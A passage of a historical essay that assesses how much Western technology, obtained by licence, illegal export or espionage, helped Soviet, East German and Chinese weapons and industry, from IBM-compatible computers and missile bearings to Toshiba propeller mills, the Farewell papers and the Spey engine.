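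The evidence on microprocessors is less clear. Przhijalkovskiy says that Soviet industry copied only an 8-bit Intel processor, and that manufacturers could not build 16-bit and 32-bit personal computers until after 1990, when they could buy chips abroad. He seems to be wrong about the 16-bit chips, since the CIA had listed a Soviet copy of Intel's 16-bit 8086 by 1983. If he is right that there was no 32-bit copy, that would not prove that the gap had widened, because Intel's 32-bit 80386 was only six years old when the Soviet Union broke up, and the 8086 had taken about six years to copy.

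### Military uses

Military use is best documented for the simplest chips. According to the Defense Department, the Soviets used their copies of the Texas Instruments family in both strategic and tactical weapons from the mid-1970s, with important improvements in quality. There is less evidence for microprocessors. In March 1985 the CIA had reliable reports of Soviet interest in using them for military purposes, but could not identify a single Soviet weapon that contained one. Its analysts expected firm evidence to emerge eventually.

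Ryad was a military project as well as a civilian one. The Defence Ministry supervised the final stage of its development and insisted that all the equipment withstand a shock of 15 times the force of gravity. This made the computers heavier and more expensive, although the ministry bought no more than a fifth of them. The Soviets also based the disk drives in the military versions on Western ones. But in 1977 the CIA expected the armed forces to have to wait until the 1980s for Ryads powerful enough for complex work such as command and control.

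The Soviet armed forces probably lagged less in computing than the country as a whole, because they had first choice of components and civilian users bore most of the shortages. The CIA believed in 1985 that the country had enough computers for urgent military and civilian projects that needed only a few machines. Soviet computing was weakest where computing speed mattered most, as in ballistic missile defence.

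### Did copying entrench the lag?

Malinovsky, who had designed computers in Kiev, calls the IBM decision the first step in surrendering a leading position that Soviet computer scientists had won in the 1950s and 1960s, and the copying of American microprocessors the second. A country that copies finished products starts each project several years late, and by the time the copy works, the original's maker has moved on to a newer product. His American editor noted that this interpretation was Malinovsky's own.

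The CIA's 1980 study supports part of his argument. Once the bloc's users had written programs for Ryad, Ryad's designers had to keep following IBM or make those programs useless. IBM was also moving more of its operating systems into secret microcode, so the analysts expected the bloc to need more espionage just to stay compatible. Soviet programmers had made no significant improvements to IBM's systems, and the analysts doubted that they understood the reasons for IBM's design choices. The programmers might have learned more by writing their own system, even if it was worse.

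Levin and Przhijalkovskiy reply that Ryad adopted a world standard. About 85% of civilian users in the West had computers with IBM's architecture. Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi also chose to build compatible machines, and two of them used gate arrays before IBM did. This is hard for Malinovsky to answer, because if following IBM's architecture had been enough to hold a country back, it should have held back Japan.

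Soviet designers who did not copy IBM were also late. Lebedev's old institute developed its own supercomputers, the Elbrus series, but in 1985 the CIA did not think the Soviet Union had a supercomputer yet, nine years after an American company first delivered one. The CIA attributed the lag mostly to problems in the Soviet system, including rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and managers with no reason to take risks. These problems would also have affected an improved Ural.

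Soviet factories built 325 computers across Rameev's three compatible Ural models, while Soviet and Bulgarian factories together built nearly 17,000 Ryads. Some of that difference reflects the government's funding of Ryad, and it might have funded the Ural as generously. But Rameev would still have needed chips from the same factories, and his users would have had far fewer programs.

The partnership with ICL is more plausibly a missed opportunity, because it would have brought training and regular contact with people who knew how the system worked. The Bucy report rated that kind of exchange among the most effective ways to transfer technology. Levin counters that ICL fell steadily further behind IBM. Western governments probably would not have let the partnership continue, either. IBM held talks with the Soviet radio ministry in the mid-1970s but could not get Washington's approval, and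 the talks ended in 1979 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Copying IBM's architecture therefore probably did not cause the lag, though it gave Soviet programmers less practice in designing large systems. Tupolev could stop copying Boeing after one aircraft, the B-29, but Ryad's designers had to follow IBM for as long as their customers wanted to keep their programs. Many customers kept using those programs even after the Ryad factories closed, and about 1,500 replaced their Ryads with cheap second-hand IBM computers.

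## Machine tools sold for missile bearings and submarine propellers

Soviet computer designers often knew which chip they wanted but had no factory that could make it well. Weapons designers had similar trouble with some mechanical parts, but the Soviet Union could sometimes buy the machines needed to make them. In 1972 the United States licensed the sale of American grinding machines for miniature ball bearings, and critics blamed this sale for making Soviet missiles accurate. In the early 1980s a Japanese company and a Norwegian one illegally supplied machines for shaping ships' propellers, and critics blamed these machines for making Soviet submarines quiet. In both cases the Soviets were buying what the Bucy report called keystone equipment, the one machine missing from a production line.

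### Bearings and missile accuracy

A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight. Its warheads then coast for thousands of kilometres, so a small error at the start becomes a large one at the target. While the engines burn, gyroscopes track which way the missile is pointing, and other instruments measure its acceleration. If the bearings of a gyroscope's fast-spinning wheel are slightly rough or out of round, the wheel vibrates and the gyroscope drifts away from its true direction. Manufacturers machine the bearings in these systems to tolerances as thin as a fingerprint, according to Invention & Technology's *Small Wonder*.

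Engineers usually measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half its warheads land. For a target such as a concrete missile silo, this miss distance matters much more than the size of the explosion:

effect on a hardened target ∝ (explosive yield)^⅔ ÷ (miss distance)²

Halving a missile's miss distance does as much as making its warhead eight times more powerful. Accuracy became even more important in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles with several smaller warheads, each aimed at its own target.

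### The 1972 licences

Bryant, a toolmaker in Vermont, made a grinder called the Centalign-B that could finish miniature bearings to the necessary standard. In 1961 the US Commerce Department revoked licences to sell similar machines to the Soviet Union. *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examines why the department approved such sales in 1972.

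The officials who reviewed the sale knew the machines would probably relieve a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. Four months before the approval, their committee voted unanimously to refuse the sale. The recommendation reached the White House just before President Nixon's visit to Moscow, and nobody acted on it. After Nixon returned, the government reopened the case on the grounds that the Soviets could buy comparable machines elsewhere. Nixon's stated policy ruled out that argument for exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons.

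The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing maker that had reportedly sold grinders to the Soviet Union. He watched American and Swiss machines working side by side and concluded that they were comparable. The American manufacturer and its trade association, which had an interest in the sale, agreed. The Defense Department then withdrew its objection. GAO found that the department had never considered whether the Swiss could be persuaded not to sell.

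The Soviet Union eventually imported 164 of the machines, according to *Exporting U.S. Technology*, an article on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly. The article calls them critically important for making bearings for missile guidance systems. A stronger charge became common later in the decade, that the grinders had made the new Soviet multiple-warhead missiles accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos.

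### What the missile records show

Documents that became available after the Cold War make it possible to test this charge. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. His papers give the dates and accuracy of each generation of Soviet missile.

| Soviet missiles | Development began | Entered service | Miss distance |
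|---|---|---|---|
| UR-100K, with one warhead | 1969 | 1971 | 960 m |
| First multiple-warhead missiles (R-36M, MR UR-100, UR-100N) | 1969–70 | 1974–75 | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions of those three | 1976 | 1979 | 350–430 m |
| R-36M2 and silo-based RT-23UTTH | 1983 | 1987–88 | 220 m |

The grinders probably came too late to do much for the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles, which weren't very accurate anyway. These missiles were already under development two or three years before the licences, and the earliest entered service about two years after the licences. In those two years, the Soviets would have had to install the grinders, make bearings, build them into gyroscopes and test the missiles.

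The improved versions are more likely to have benefited from better bearings. Their designers started work in 1976, concentrated on the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads, and cut the miss distance by about 40%. But the next generation cut it by a similar proportion in the 1980s, so the improvement just after the sale was not unusual.

Part of the alarm came from mistaken American estimates. US intelligence put the miss distance of the improved missiles at 220 to 280 metres. Judging by the midpoints of the American and Soviet ranges, each warhead was about two and a half times less effective against a silo than the Americans thought. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union in 1991 barely had the ability to destroy American silos that US intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Even the Soviet figures may overstate the missiles' accuracy, because they came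 from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres and the real targets were at least 8,000 kilometres away.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie raised a different doubt in his history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He reports that Soviet designers used instruments with gas bearings, which support a moving part on a film of pressurised gas instead of steel balls. If their best gyroscopes floated on gas, finer steel balls would have helped them less than Americans assumed. This doesn't settle the matter, because a gyroscope has several bearings, and its wheel can spin on balls even if the casing around it floats on gas. MacKenzie also had to rely on Western analysts' inferences from intercepted missile signals and other intelligence.

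The grinders could also have let the Soviets build more missiles, since officials in 1972 had expected them to relieve a shortage. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study of Soviet technology, Gustafson (1981) thought the sale might be a case in which one import fills a gap in an otherwise mature technology and lets production expand quickly. But he doubted that any single export could give the Soviets a sudden advantage, because a major weapon depends on so many technologies.

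Bearings do not seem to have limited the number of missiles either. The Soviet Union deployed almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles in about five years. Guidance factories would have needed only a small share of what 164 grinders could produce, and as a top priority, they would already have had first choice of Soviet bearings. Podvig thinks the main limit on deployment was the cost of converting silos. The grinders may have made more difference to users with less political influence.

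Any estimate of the time saved depends on a guess about what the Soviets would have done if Washington had refused. If they had ordered Swiss machines instead, they might have waited a year or two for delivery, and their missile programme would probably have lost less time than that. American firms were never the main source of such equipment. In 1975, their best year of the decade, they supplied 15% of the metalworking machinery that the Soviet Union bought from developed Western countries, while West German firms supplied 34%, according to the trade figures in Gustafson's study. The best evidence for a larger saving is that the Soviets still wanted American grinders 11 years after the 1961 refusal, so neither their own industry nor the Swiss had fully met their needs. But I know of no one who has traced any missile's date or accuracy to the machines.

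### The Toshiba and Kongsberg contracts

In the autumn of 1979, the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked a small Japanese trading company to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, the trading company found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. The Soviets insisted that the controllers, the computers that direct the cutting, come from Kongsberg, Norway's state-owned arms maker. They also told both firms that they wanted equipment too advanced to export legally.

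An axis is a direction in which a machine can move or turn under computer control. Two axes are enough to cut a flat outline, but a propeller blade is curved and twisted, so the cutter has to move in three directions and tilt in two more. CoCom's rules at the time allowed only controllers that could handle two axes at once. Toshiba's largest machines had nine axes. They stood two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across.

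The sellers got their export licences by lying about the goods. The details below come from Wicken and from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

| Equipment | Contract | What the sellers told officials |
|---|---|---|
| Four nine-axis MBP-110 milling machines, from Toshiba Machine | April 1981, $17.4 million | They were a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, for civilian work on Leningrad's electricity supply |
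| NC 2000 controllers and software, from Kongsberg | April 1981, about $2 million | The controllers were the permitted two-axis version, for simpler machines |
| Four five-axis MF-series milling machines, from Toshiba Machine | April 1983, $10.7 million | They were drilling machines |

Customs officers in Japan and Norway lacked the means to inspect such goods, so they relied on the paperwork. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Employees of both companies travelled there, and Kongsberg's staff trained the operators and got the controllers working. Toshiba's contract included five years of service and spare parts. The Soviets therefore also gained much of the know-how needed to run the machines, though not the ability to build their own.

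The sale came to light after the trading company dismissed its Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai. He allegedly tried to make Toshiba pay for his silence, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. By another account, the US Defense Department was already suspicious because Soviet submarines were getting quieter. Toshiba later hired a New York law firm to investigate, and the firm found disguised machine tools and burned records, according to TIME's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

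### How a propeller makes noise

During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them, so quieter submarines were harder to find. Water flowing past a submarine's tower and fins reaches the propeller at uneven speeds. The force on each blade changes as it passes through faster and slower water, which makes a regular throb. Designers can reduce this by curving the blades like sickles, so that each one enters the disturbed water gradually. At higher speeds, bubbles also form on the blades and collapse noisily, and small flaws in the blades' surface make this worse.

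A computer-controlled mill helps because it can reproduce a mathematically defined blade shape exactly every time. *Japan, Norway Rapped for Sales*, a September 1987 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, gives two reasons the Toshiba machines were unusually valuable. One or two of them could make enough propellers for a large part of the fleet, so the Soviets did not need to copy the machines. A navy can also fit a new propeller to an old submarine, whereas most other ways of quieting a submarine have to be part of its original design.

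### Which submarines the machines could have affected

The Baltic yard had installed two of the nine-axis machines by December 1983. Toshiba delivered the rest by the middle of 1984, and the five-axis machines were working by the end of that year.

The Victor III attack submarine was already quieter than earlier Soviet types when it entered service in the late 1970s. The Toshiba machines came too late to explain this, though the Soviet navy could have fitted these submarines with new propellers later.

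The first Akula attack submarine and the first Delta IV missile submarine joined the fleet around the end of 1984. Their builders could have had just enough time to fit propellers made on the new machine tools, if the yard had learned to use the tools quickly. But they must have settled the design of the hulls, engines and gears years earlier. If these submarines were quiet because of their machinery, the Soviets had planned that before Toshiba delivered anything. The machine tools could have made the most difference to submarines completed from 1985 onwards and to older ones that received new propellers.

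### Gears, spies and other suppliers

The sale allegedly made Soviet submarines 20 times quieter in a very short time. Propellers alone are unlikely to have done this, because the noise from different sources adds up:

total noise = propeller + gears + other machinery + water flowing over the hull

Even a perfectly silent propeller could cut a submarine's total noise to a twentieth only if the old propeller had made at least 95% of it. That is conceivable at high speed, but much less likely for a submarine moving slowly on patrol.

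Gears caused much of the noise in Soviet submarines. In *A Russian Discussion of Submarine Gear Noise (Dated But Still Useful)*, Rule (2014), an American specialist in submarine sound, quotes a Russian expert who says Soviet missile submarines became much quieter only with the Delta IV. The expert credits active noise suppression and a tenfold improvement in the accuracy of gears, shafts and propellers. Cutting gear teeth to within 0.01 millimetres instead of 0.1 reportedly reduced noise by 30 to 40 decibels, or by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. Rule explains that badly fitting teeth slap together, and that some gear systems are noisier at very low speeds. Flexible mountings under the machinery can also reduce the vibration that reaches the hull.

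This evidence suggests that Toshiba's machines may have helped, since the Russian expert's list includes propellers. But the yard would have needed different machines to cut gears, and a propeller mill would not have improved the engine mountings.

Espionage may have prompted the Soviets to make their submarines quieter. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold them the keys to American naval codes from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, some people suggested that the Soviets had known about Western silencing methods for years but began to use them only after Walker's ring revealed how noisy their submarines were. This would explain both the Victor III and the approach to Toshiba in 1979. It would also mean that the Soviet navy was already determined to quiet its submarines, and that the milling machines helped with one part of a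 larger effort.

Toshiba may not have been the only possible source. GAO reported that American officials reviewing a different sale in 1972 saw evidence that as many as three European manufacturers had already exported computer-controlled machine tools to the Soviet Union. Those machines may not have been good enough for propellers, but the Soviets evidently did not need nine axes for every job, since their second order from Toshiba was for five-axis machines.

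The Soviets took about four years to get from their first enquiry to working machines. If Japan had refused the licence in 1981, and they had found another seller and taken as long again, they would have had the machines in 1985:

time saved = 1985 − 1983 = about two years

The figure would be higher if no other company had been willing to break the rules, and lower if the Soviets had used simpler machines and finished the blades by hand. It applies only to precise propellers, not to quiet submarines as a whole.

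### The damage estimates

King's College London reports allegations that the sale did between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage to the US Navy, without saying who made either estimate. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the US government put the figure at about $30 billion, the expected cost of a new generation of equipment for finding submarines. The government was seeking compensation from Japan and Norway at the time.

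Charging the whole $30 billion to Toshiba and Kongsberg assumes that Soviet submarines would otherwise have stayed noisy. If the sale only made them quieter sooner, the United States had to buy the same equipment earlier than planned. Bringing $30 billion of spending forward by two years, at an interest rate of 5%, costs much less:

30 − 30 ÷ 1.05² = about $2.8 billion

This leaves out the military risk in the meantime, which is hard to price. Still, changing one assumption about what the Soviets would have done without help cuts the estimated cost by a factor of ten. The estimates vary by a factor of a hundred, which suggests that the people making them were answering different questions, and neither the highest nor the lowest is much use as a measure of what the Soviets gained.

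Politics also pushed the numbers up. The United States had a large trade deficit with Japan, and at least one Japanese newspaper said American anger was more about trade than submarines. A member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and two senior executives of its parent company resigned.

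## What Soviet and East German records say espionage saved

Americans who tried to estimate the cost of the Toshiba sale had to guess what the Soviet navy had gained from it. But for military research as a whole, the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which oversaw weapons development, added up each year how much Western technology had helped Soviet designers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, left a database of almost 190,000 items from informants in the West, and two economists have compared it with the performance of East German industry.

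### Orders and accounts

A Soviet weapons designer who wanted a Western product or document asked for it through his ministry. The VPK, whose members included the ministers of nine defence industries, turned requests from 12 ministries into lists of "requirements". The US Office of the Secretary of Defense described the system in its 1985 report on Soviet acquisitions. An entry listed the item, the ministry that wanted it, the agency assigned to get it and the most that agency could spend. One entry from the late 1970s was for computer memory for a cruise missile. Three ministries wanted it, and the VPK graded it "most critical" and allowed 170,000 roubles. Another, from the early 1980s, allowed up to 4.5 million roubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet collectors obtained one, and engineers copied its design.

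The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases. It divided the orders among the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), at least four other Soviet agencies and the spy services of Eastern Europe. Each ministry then assessed what it had received. The VPK combined the assessments in an annual report to the country's leaders and sent copies to the collecting agencies.

These accounts reached the West through Vladimir Vetrov, a colonel in Line X, the KGB section that stole technology. He worked secretly for French intelligence, which called him "Farewell". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), he supplied enough documents to fill a large room, and the French began sharing them with Washington in the summer of 1981. In 1982 Vetrov tried to kill his mistress and fatally stabbed a passer-by who came to help her. A court sent him to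 a labour camp for murder. The KGB discovered his spying the next year and executed him.

The Pentagon published its findings from the documents in September 1985 without naming the organisation that had written them up. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at its identity when he sent copies to friends, telling them they might find "the graphics and style familiar".

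### What the VPK counted

The main figures in the 1985 report are these:

| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Military research projects that benefited | over 4,000 a year in the late 1970s, over 5,000 in the early 1980s |
| Requests met, wholly or partly | about a third each year |
| Western hardware obtained, 1976–80 | over 30,000 pieces, of which engineers used about 50% |
| Technical documents obtained, 1976–80 | over 400,000, of which engineers used about 20% |
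| Research costs saved, 1976–80 | 1.4 billion roubles |
| Time saved on projects at an advanced stage | up to two years |
| Time saved on projects at an early stage | up to five years |

Each year, Western material let designers skip or shorten a stage of work in a little over a thousand projects, roughly a quarter of those counted as benefiting. The rest did not necessarily save any time. The material raised the technical level of the product in several thousand projects, changed the approach in about a hundred, and prompted several hundred new ones.

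*Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.* (Weisskopf, 1985), a Washington Post article on the study, misreported the 50% and 20% as the share of targeted items that spies had obtained, when they are the share of what spies obtained that engineers went on to use. The National Academies panel of 1987 reported that collectors had fully met half of all requests in 1976–80, which seems to conflict with the figure of a third a year. Both could be right, because a request unmet one year usually stayed on the list for the next.

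The 1.4 billion roubles saved look small beside the VPK's purchasing fund, which came to about 2.5 billion over five years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the VPK may not have spent the whole fund, and the savings cover only some acquisitions, leave out capital costs, and count a recurring benefit for one year only. But the VPK's figures offer little support for the boast of Line X officers that their haul was sometimes worth more than the KGB's entire budget. If the figures are anywhere near right, the Soviet government was paying mainly for better weapons, with cheaper research as a secondary benefit.

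Most of the value came from a small part of the material collected. Of the 3,500 requests fully met in 1976–80, Soviet evaluators put only 5% to 10%, or 175 to 350, in the most significant class. Spy services helped to obtain about 90% of the most significant material. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which mostly collected openly, met about 20% of all the satisfied requests but supplied only about 5% of the most significant items. Yet about 90% of the documents that arrived each year were unclassified. The small contribution from open collection fits the Corson panel's finding that open science had contributed little, though an evaluator would find it easier to credit a stolen blueprint than an idea from a journal.

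### Five years on a radar

Some of the most valuable documents described the radar of the American F-18 fighter. When a fighter's radar points downwards, the strong echo from the ground can hide a low-flying aircraft. A "look-down" radar can tell them apart because the aircraft's motion relative to the ground gives its echo a different frequency. The F-18 documents included fast Fourier transforms, a quick way for a computer to sort a signal by frequency, along with methods for mapping terrain and sharpening the radar image. Soviet engineers built these into the radars of their newest fighters.

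The Soviets estimated that the documents had saved their aviation and radar industries 35 million roubles and about five years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense did not publish the dates behind this estimate, so nobody can check it as they can for the Nene engine. The labour figures don't help much, because American officials said only that they thought the saving included over a thousand man-years of research. Elsewhere they equated half a billion roubles with 100,000 man-years, and at that rate of 5,000 roubles per man-year, 35 million roubles would be 7,000 man-years.

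The documents could have saved five years, because they let Soviet engineers go straight to a design that they knew would work. But the engineers had already made some progress. Weisskopf recalled that when the Carter administration decided against producing the B-1 bomber in 1977, officials said Soviet progress on a look-down radar would make it hard for the bomber to survive. The documents therefore probably sped up an existing project, and the time they saved depends on how fast that project would have gone without them.

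### Better weapons on the same schedule

Despite these savings, the 1985 report concludes that the basic time the Soviet Union needed to field its advanced weapons remained "about the same", though the weapons were better.

Both statements can be true. Suppose Soviet designers normally took ten years to develop a fighter. They want the next one to have a much better radar, which would stretch the work to 13 years if they did it alone. With stolen documents they finish in ten:

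time saved = 13 − 10 = three years

An outside observer would see another ten-year project, because the designers spent the three years they saved on a better radar instead of an earlier delivery. Soviet procedure encouraged this. Officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it, so a designer who received help had good reason to aim higher.

A weapon can't be finished until its slowest part is ready, and for the first Soviet bomb that part was probably plutonium. If a fighter's engine is late, having the radar five years early doesn't bring the delivery date forward. The documents also mostly shortened research, while the American officials thought the Soviets' main weakness was manufacturing advanced devices in quantity. Saving five years on the radar may therefore have given the Soviet air force a more dangerous fighter on the original date, rather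 than a fighter five years sooner.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The ministries that reported the savings had also ordered the material, so a ministry that wanted more from the West next year had every reason to report that last year's had been useful. The KGB and GRU had no reason to object. The National Academies panel warned that the Farewell papers might have inflated their writers' success. American officials conceded that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate, but thought the rouble figures conservative because they left out capital costs. That omission could offset exaggeration in the rouble figures, but not in the estimates of years saved, which came from the same managers. The Soviet bomb physicists had their own reputations to defend, which gave them a motive to play down the value of espionage, and their estimates were low.

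The Pentagon was having trouble getting the tighter controls it wanted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the FBI thought the losses were being overstated, and the Pentagon's own technology experts feared that more secrecy would slow American research. One Pentagon security official told the magazine that Soviet thefts had cut the American lead in half. Yet the 1985 report included some facts that weakened the case for tighter controls, such as the unchanged schedule and the large share of material that Soviet engineers never used.

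The National Academies panel, which had also seen secret intelligence, was less alarmed. It judged that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in most dual-use technologies and not catching up, although many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones. It was unconvinced by a separate Pentagon study that tried to estimate the Soviet savings and the cost to the West of responding.

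The panel's judgement does not refute the VPK's accounts, because a country can save years on many projects and still be just as far behind if its rival also advances. Without the stolen technology, the Soviet Union might have fallen further behind. But the panel suspected that dependence on outdated Western equipment might have preserved the Soviet lag or even widened it, particularly in computing.

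The panel also pointed out that the Soviets had obtained look-down radar through espionage, which export controls do little to prevent. The F-18 case was therefore a poor argument for the controls on civilian goods that the Pentagon wanted.

### Equipment without teaching

The Bucy report gave low or mixed ratings to equipment and products that came without know-how. The 1985 report argued instead that such sales mattered in the long term, and that the West should guard dual-use products as carefully as the know-how behind them. It said the Soviets acquired more equipment than know-how and found the equipment more immediately useful.

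The officials' best evidence came from factories. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, much of it through dealers who falsified export licences or set up dummy companies. The West led in microelectronics by 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and the officials attributed most of the later reduction, to between four and six years, to this equipment. Soviet engineers also obtained a complete set of machines for making printed circuit boards and copied it for 11 production lines in the missile, radar, and armour and optics industries.

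The officials were probably right about production equipment. Bucy's panels had asked how much a buyer learns from each kind of sale, but a factory manager cares mainly about what a machine can make. Soviet industry already had engineers who could run a diffusion furnace without a Western instructor. Bucy's task force had also made an exception for keystone equipment, and some of the chip-making machines fit that description well. But factories did not always get full use of the equipment. The Japanese memory plant in Yerevan produced only a fraction of what it could have.

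The case is weaker for products in general. The Soviets asked for hardware more often than for documents, but left half the hardware they got unused. The most impressive single saving in the report, the one from the F-18 radar, came from documents full of design know-how, which Bucy's panels had said mattered most.

### The Stasi's database

The VPK's figures rest on the judgement of people who stood to gain from them. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) instead uses economic statistics to estimate what spying was worth to East Germany.

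The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged every scientific or technical item an informant sent, along with its date, source and some keywords. The log survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck and lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

East German companies could ask spies for specific technology, much as Soviet designers did. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Stasi informants supplied part of what he requested in several deliveries in 1988.

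Glitz and Meyersson assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries and counted the items relevant to each. They then worked out each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces after allowing for the amount of labour and capital it uses. Better technology is one of the things that raises it. The economists tested whether industries that received more information went on to close more of their productivity gap with West Germany:

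change in the gap over three years = −0.049 × items per million euros of output in the previous three years + other influences

The other influences include patents, the size of the gap at the start, and anything specific to an industry or a year. The gap is measured in logarithms, so a change of 0.01 is about 1%. The flow of information typically varied by 1.4 items per million euros (one standard deviation), and an increase of that size narrowed the gap by about 7%.

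The government may have sent spies after industries it already expected to improve, in which case spying would appear to work even if the information was useless. To guard against this, the economists reran the test using the information they would expect from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not easily move to other industries. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the original. The economists also checked other Western countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information, and found no systematic effect on their productivity gap with West Germany.

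### How much productivity it bought

By 1989 West German industry was on average 189% more productive than East German industry. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. Electronics, by far the Stasi's biggest target, gained much more. Its gap was 416%, and they estimated that it would have been 562% without espionage.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) gave a higher overall figure in the published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. Without espionage, they found, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's. Put in the same terms, the 2017 estimate comes to only about 2%:

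(1 + 1.89) ÷ (1 + 1.953) = 0.979, or about 2% lower

If the two averages are comparable, the estimate grew sixfold between versions. East German productivity rose by about 1.5% a year in this period, so two decades of spying were worth between just over one and about nine years of growth. The economists have much stronger evidence that espionage helped than of how much it helped.

Two of their other findings fit the Soviet accounts. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, as the VPK's evaluators had also found. A given amount of information helped most in industries already close to West German standards, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters.

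### What spying displaced

Glitz and Meyersson also found that East German industries receiving more stolen information applied for fewer patents, and concluded that espionage had crowded out ordinary research. Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" rather than to become a world leader, according to the website OODA Loop.

Patents are an imperfect measure of how much research a company does. A company that copies a West German process has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers worked hard to get the process running. Some of the missing patents may therefore reflect a change in the kind of research companies did rather than a drop in the amount.

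The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files, thinks the programme ultimately failed because secrecy stifled the open exchange that good research needs. Glitz and Meyersson accept that East Germany's own research suffered, but call the programme a success because productivity rose anyway. But they judge it over two decades, and a country that neglects its own research may suffer for it later. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, before any such long-term effect could be observed.

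### From factories to weapons

The study of East Germany provides little direct evidence about weapons. "Military technology" was one of the Stasi's most common keywords, but Glitz and Meyersson left military and aerospace items out of their 16 industries. Productivity would also be a poor measure of such items, because a better guidance system might make a missile far more dangerous without raising the output of the factory that builds it.

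The study does show that stolen information could improve an industry's actual performance, not just the performance it reported to the ministry. The effect on weapons may well have been larger, since communist governments usually gave military projects the best engineers and materials. But East German statistics would not include much of that benefit, because it would have gone to the Soviet Union. East Germany's spies were among the most successful of those who collected for the VPK, and a document they passed to Moscow could improve a Soviet missile.

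## Foreign engines and fighters in China

Soviet weapons designers never had to copy anything as complicated as a stealth fighter. Gilli and Gilli argue, mainly from China's experience, that modern weapons have become too complex for imitation to save much time. China's aircraft industry has had plenty of help since 1975, including a licence to build a British engine, Russian kits for building a fighter, and stolen files on American aircraft.

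### The Spey licence

In 1975 Rolls-Royce licensed China to build the Spey Mk 202, the engine of Britain's F-4 Phantom fighters. The Spey is a turbofan, a jet engine whose fan pushes some of the air around the hot core instead of through it, which saves fuel. According to *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019), the Spey was a generation ahead of anything Chinese factories could make. The engine factory in Xi'an also acquired advanced machine tools and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training.

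The Bucy report had given a high rating to licences that included extensive teaching, but this one went badly. Xi'an agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits. The Chinese side believed that taking a few samples apart would show them how to make the rest. Rolls-Royce's advisers replied that workers master an engine by producing it in quantity. The advisers couldn't help much, because the Chinese kept them out of the workshops and came to their hotels to ask questions instead.

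By 1982 Xi'an had built some Spey engines, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (5)* called expensive failures. China had bought the licence before designing an aircraft to use the engine. The air force thought the engine was too small for bombers and too large for fighters, and refused to buy it.

The work revived in the 1990s. Rolls-Royce and the Xi'an company opened a joint factory in 1996 to make turbine blades and other parts for civilian engines. In 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China 90 reconditioned Speys for the JH-7 fighter-bomber. China certified its own version of the engine, the WS-9, in 2003. By spring 2009, 33 years after the licence, it was building the WS-9 entirely from domestic parts, according to a military newspaper article cited in China Defense Blog's *JH-7A's WS-9 Qinling engine* (2010). Soviet factories had copied the much simpler Nene in about 18 months without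 a licence.

Some of the delay was technical. Mauro Gilli told Gady, a journalist at The Diplomat, that impurities in a cast turbine blade, or small variations in the width of its cooling holes, can cause a catastrophe. But Cheung and colleagues put more weight on politics and money. China's leaders gave priority to missiles and nuclear weapons, the Cultural Revolution disrupted the factories, and military budgets fell sharply in the 1980s. For an earlier jet engine, the WP-6, China spent 150 million yuan over 20 years, about 5% of the cost of a comparable Western programme. The Soviet Union also stopped training Chinese engineers when the two countries fell out in 1960, which left the industry short of experienced people.

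The 33 years are a poor measure of how hard the Spey was to copy, because China was barely trying for much of that time. The licence probably saved no time on this engine. A more powerful Chinese engine, the WS-10, had passed its life tests by 2005, so Chinese engineers could presumably have built something like the Spey by then without the licence. But they may have learned some of what they needed for the WS-10 from the Spey.

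### The Su-27 and the J-11B

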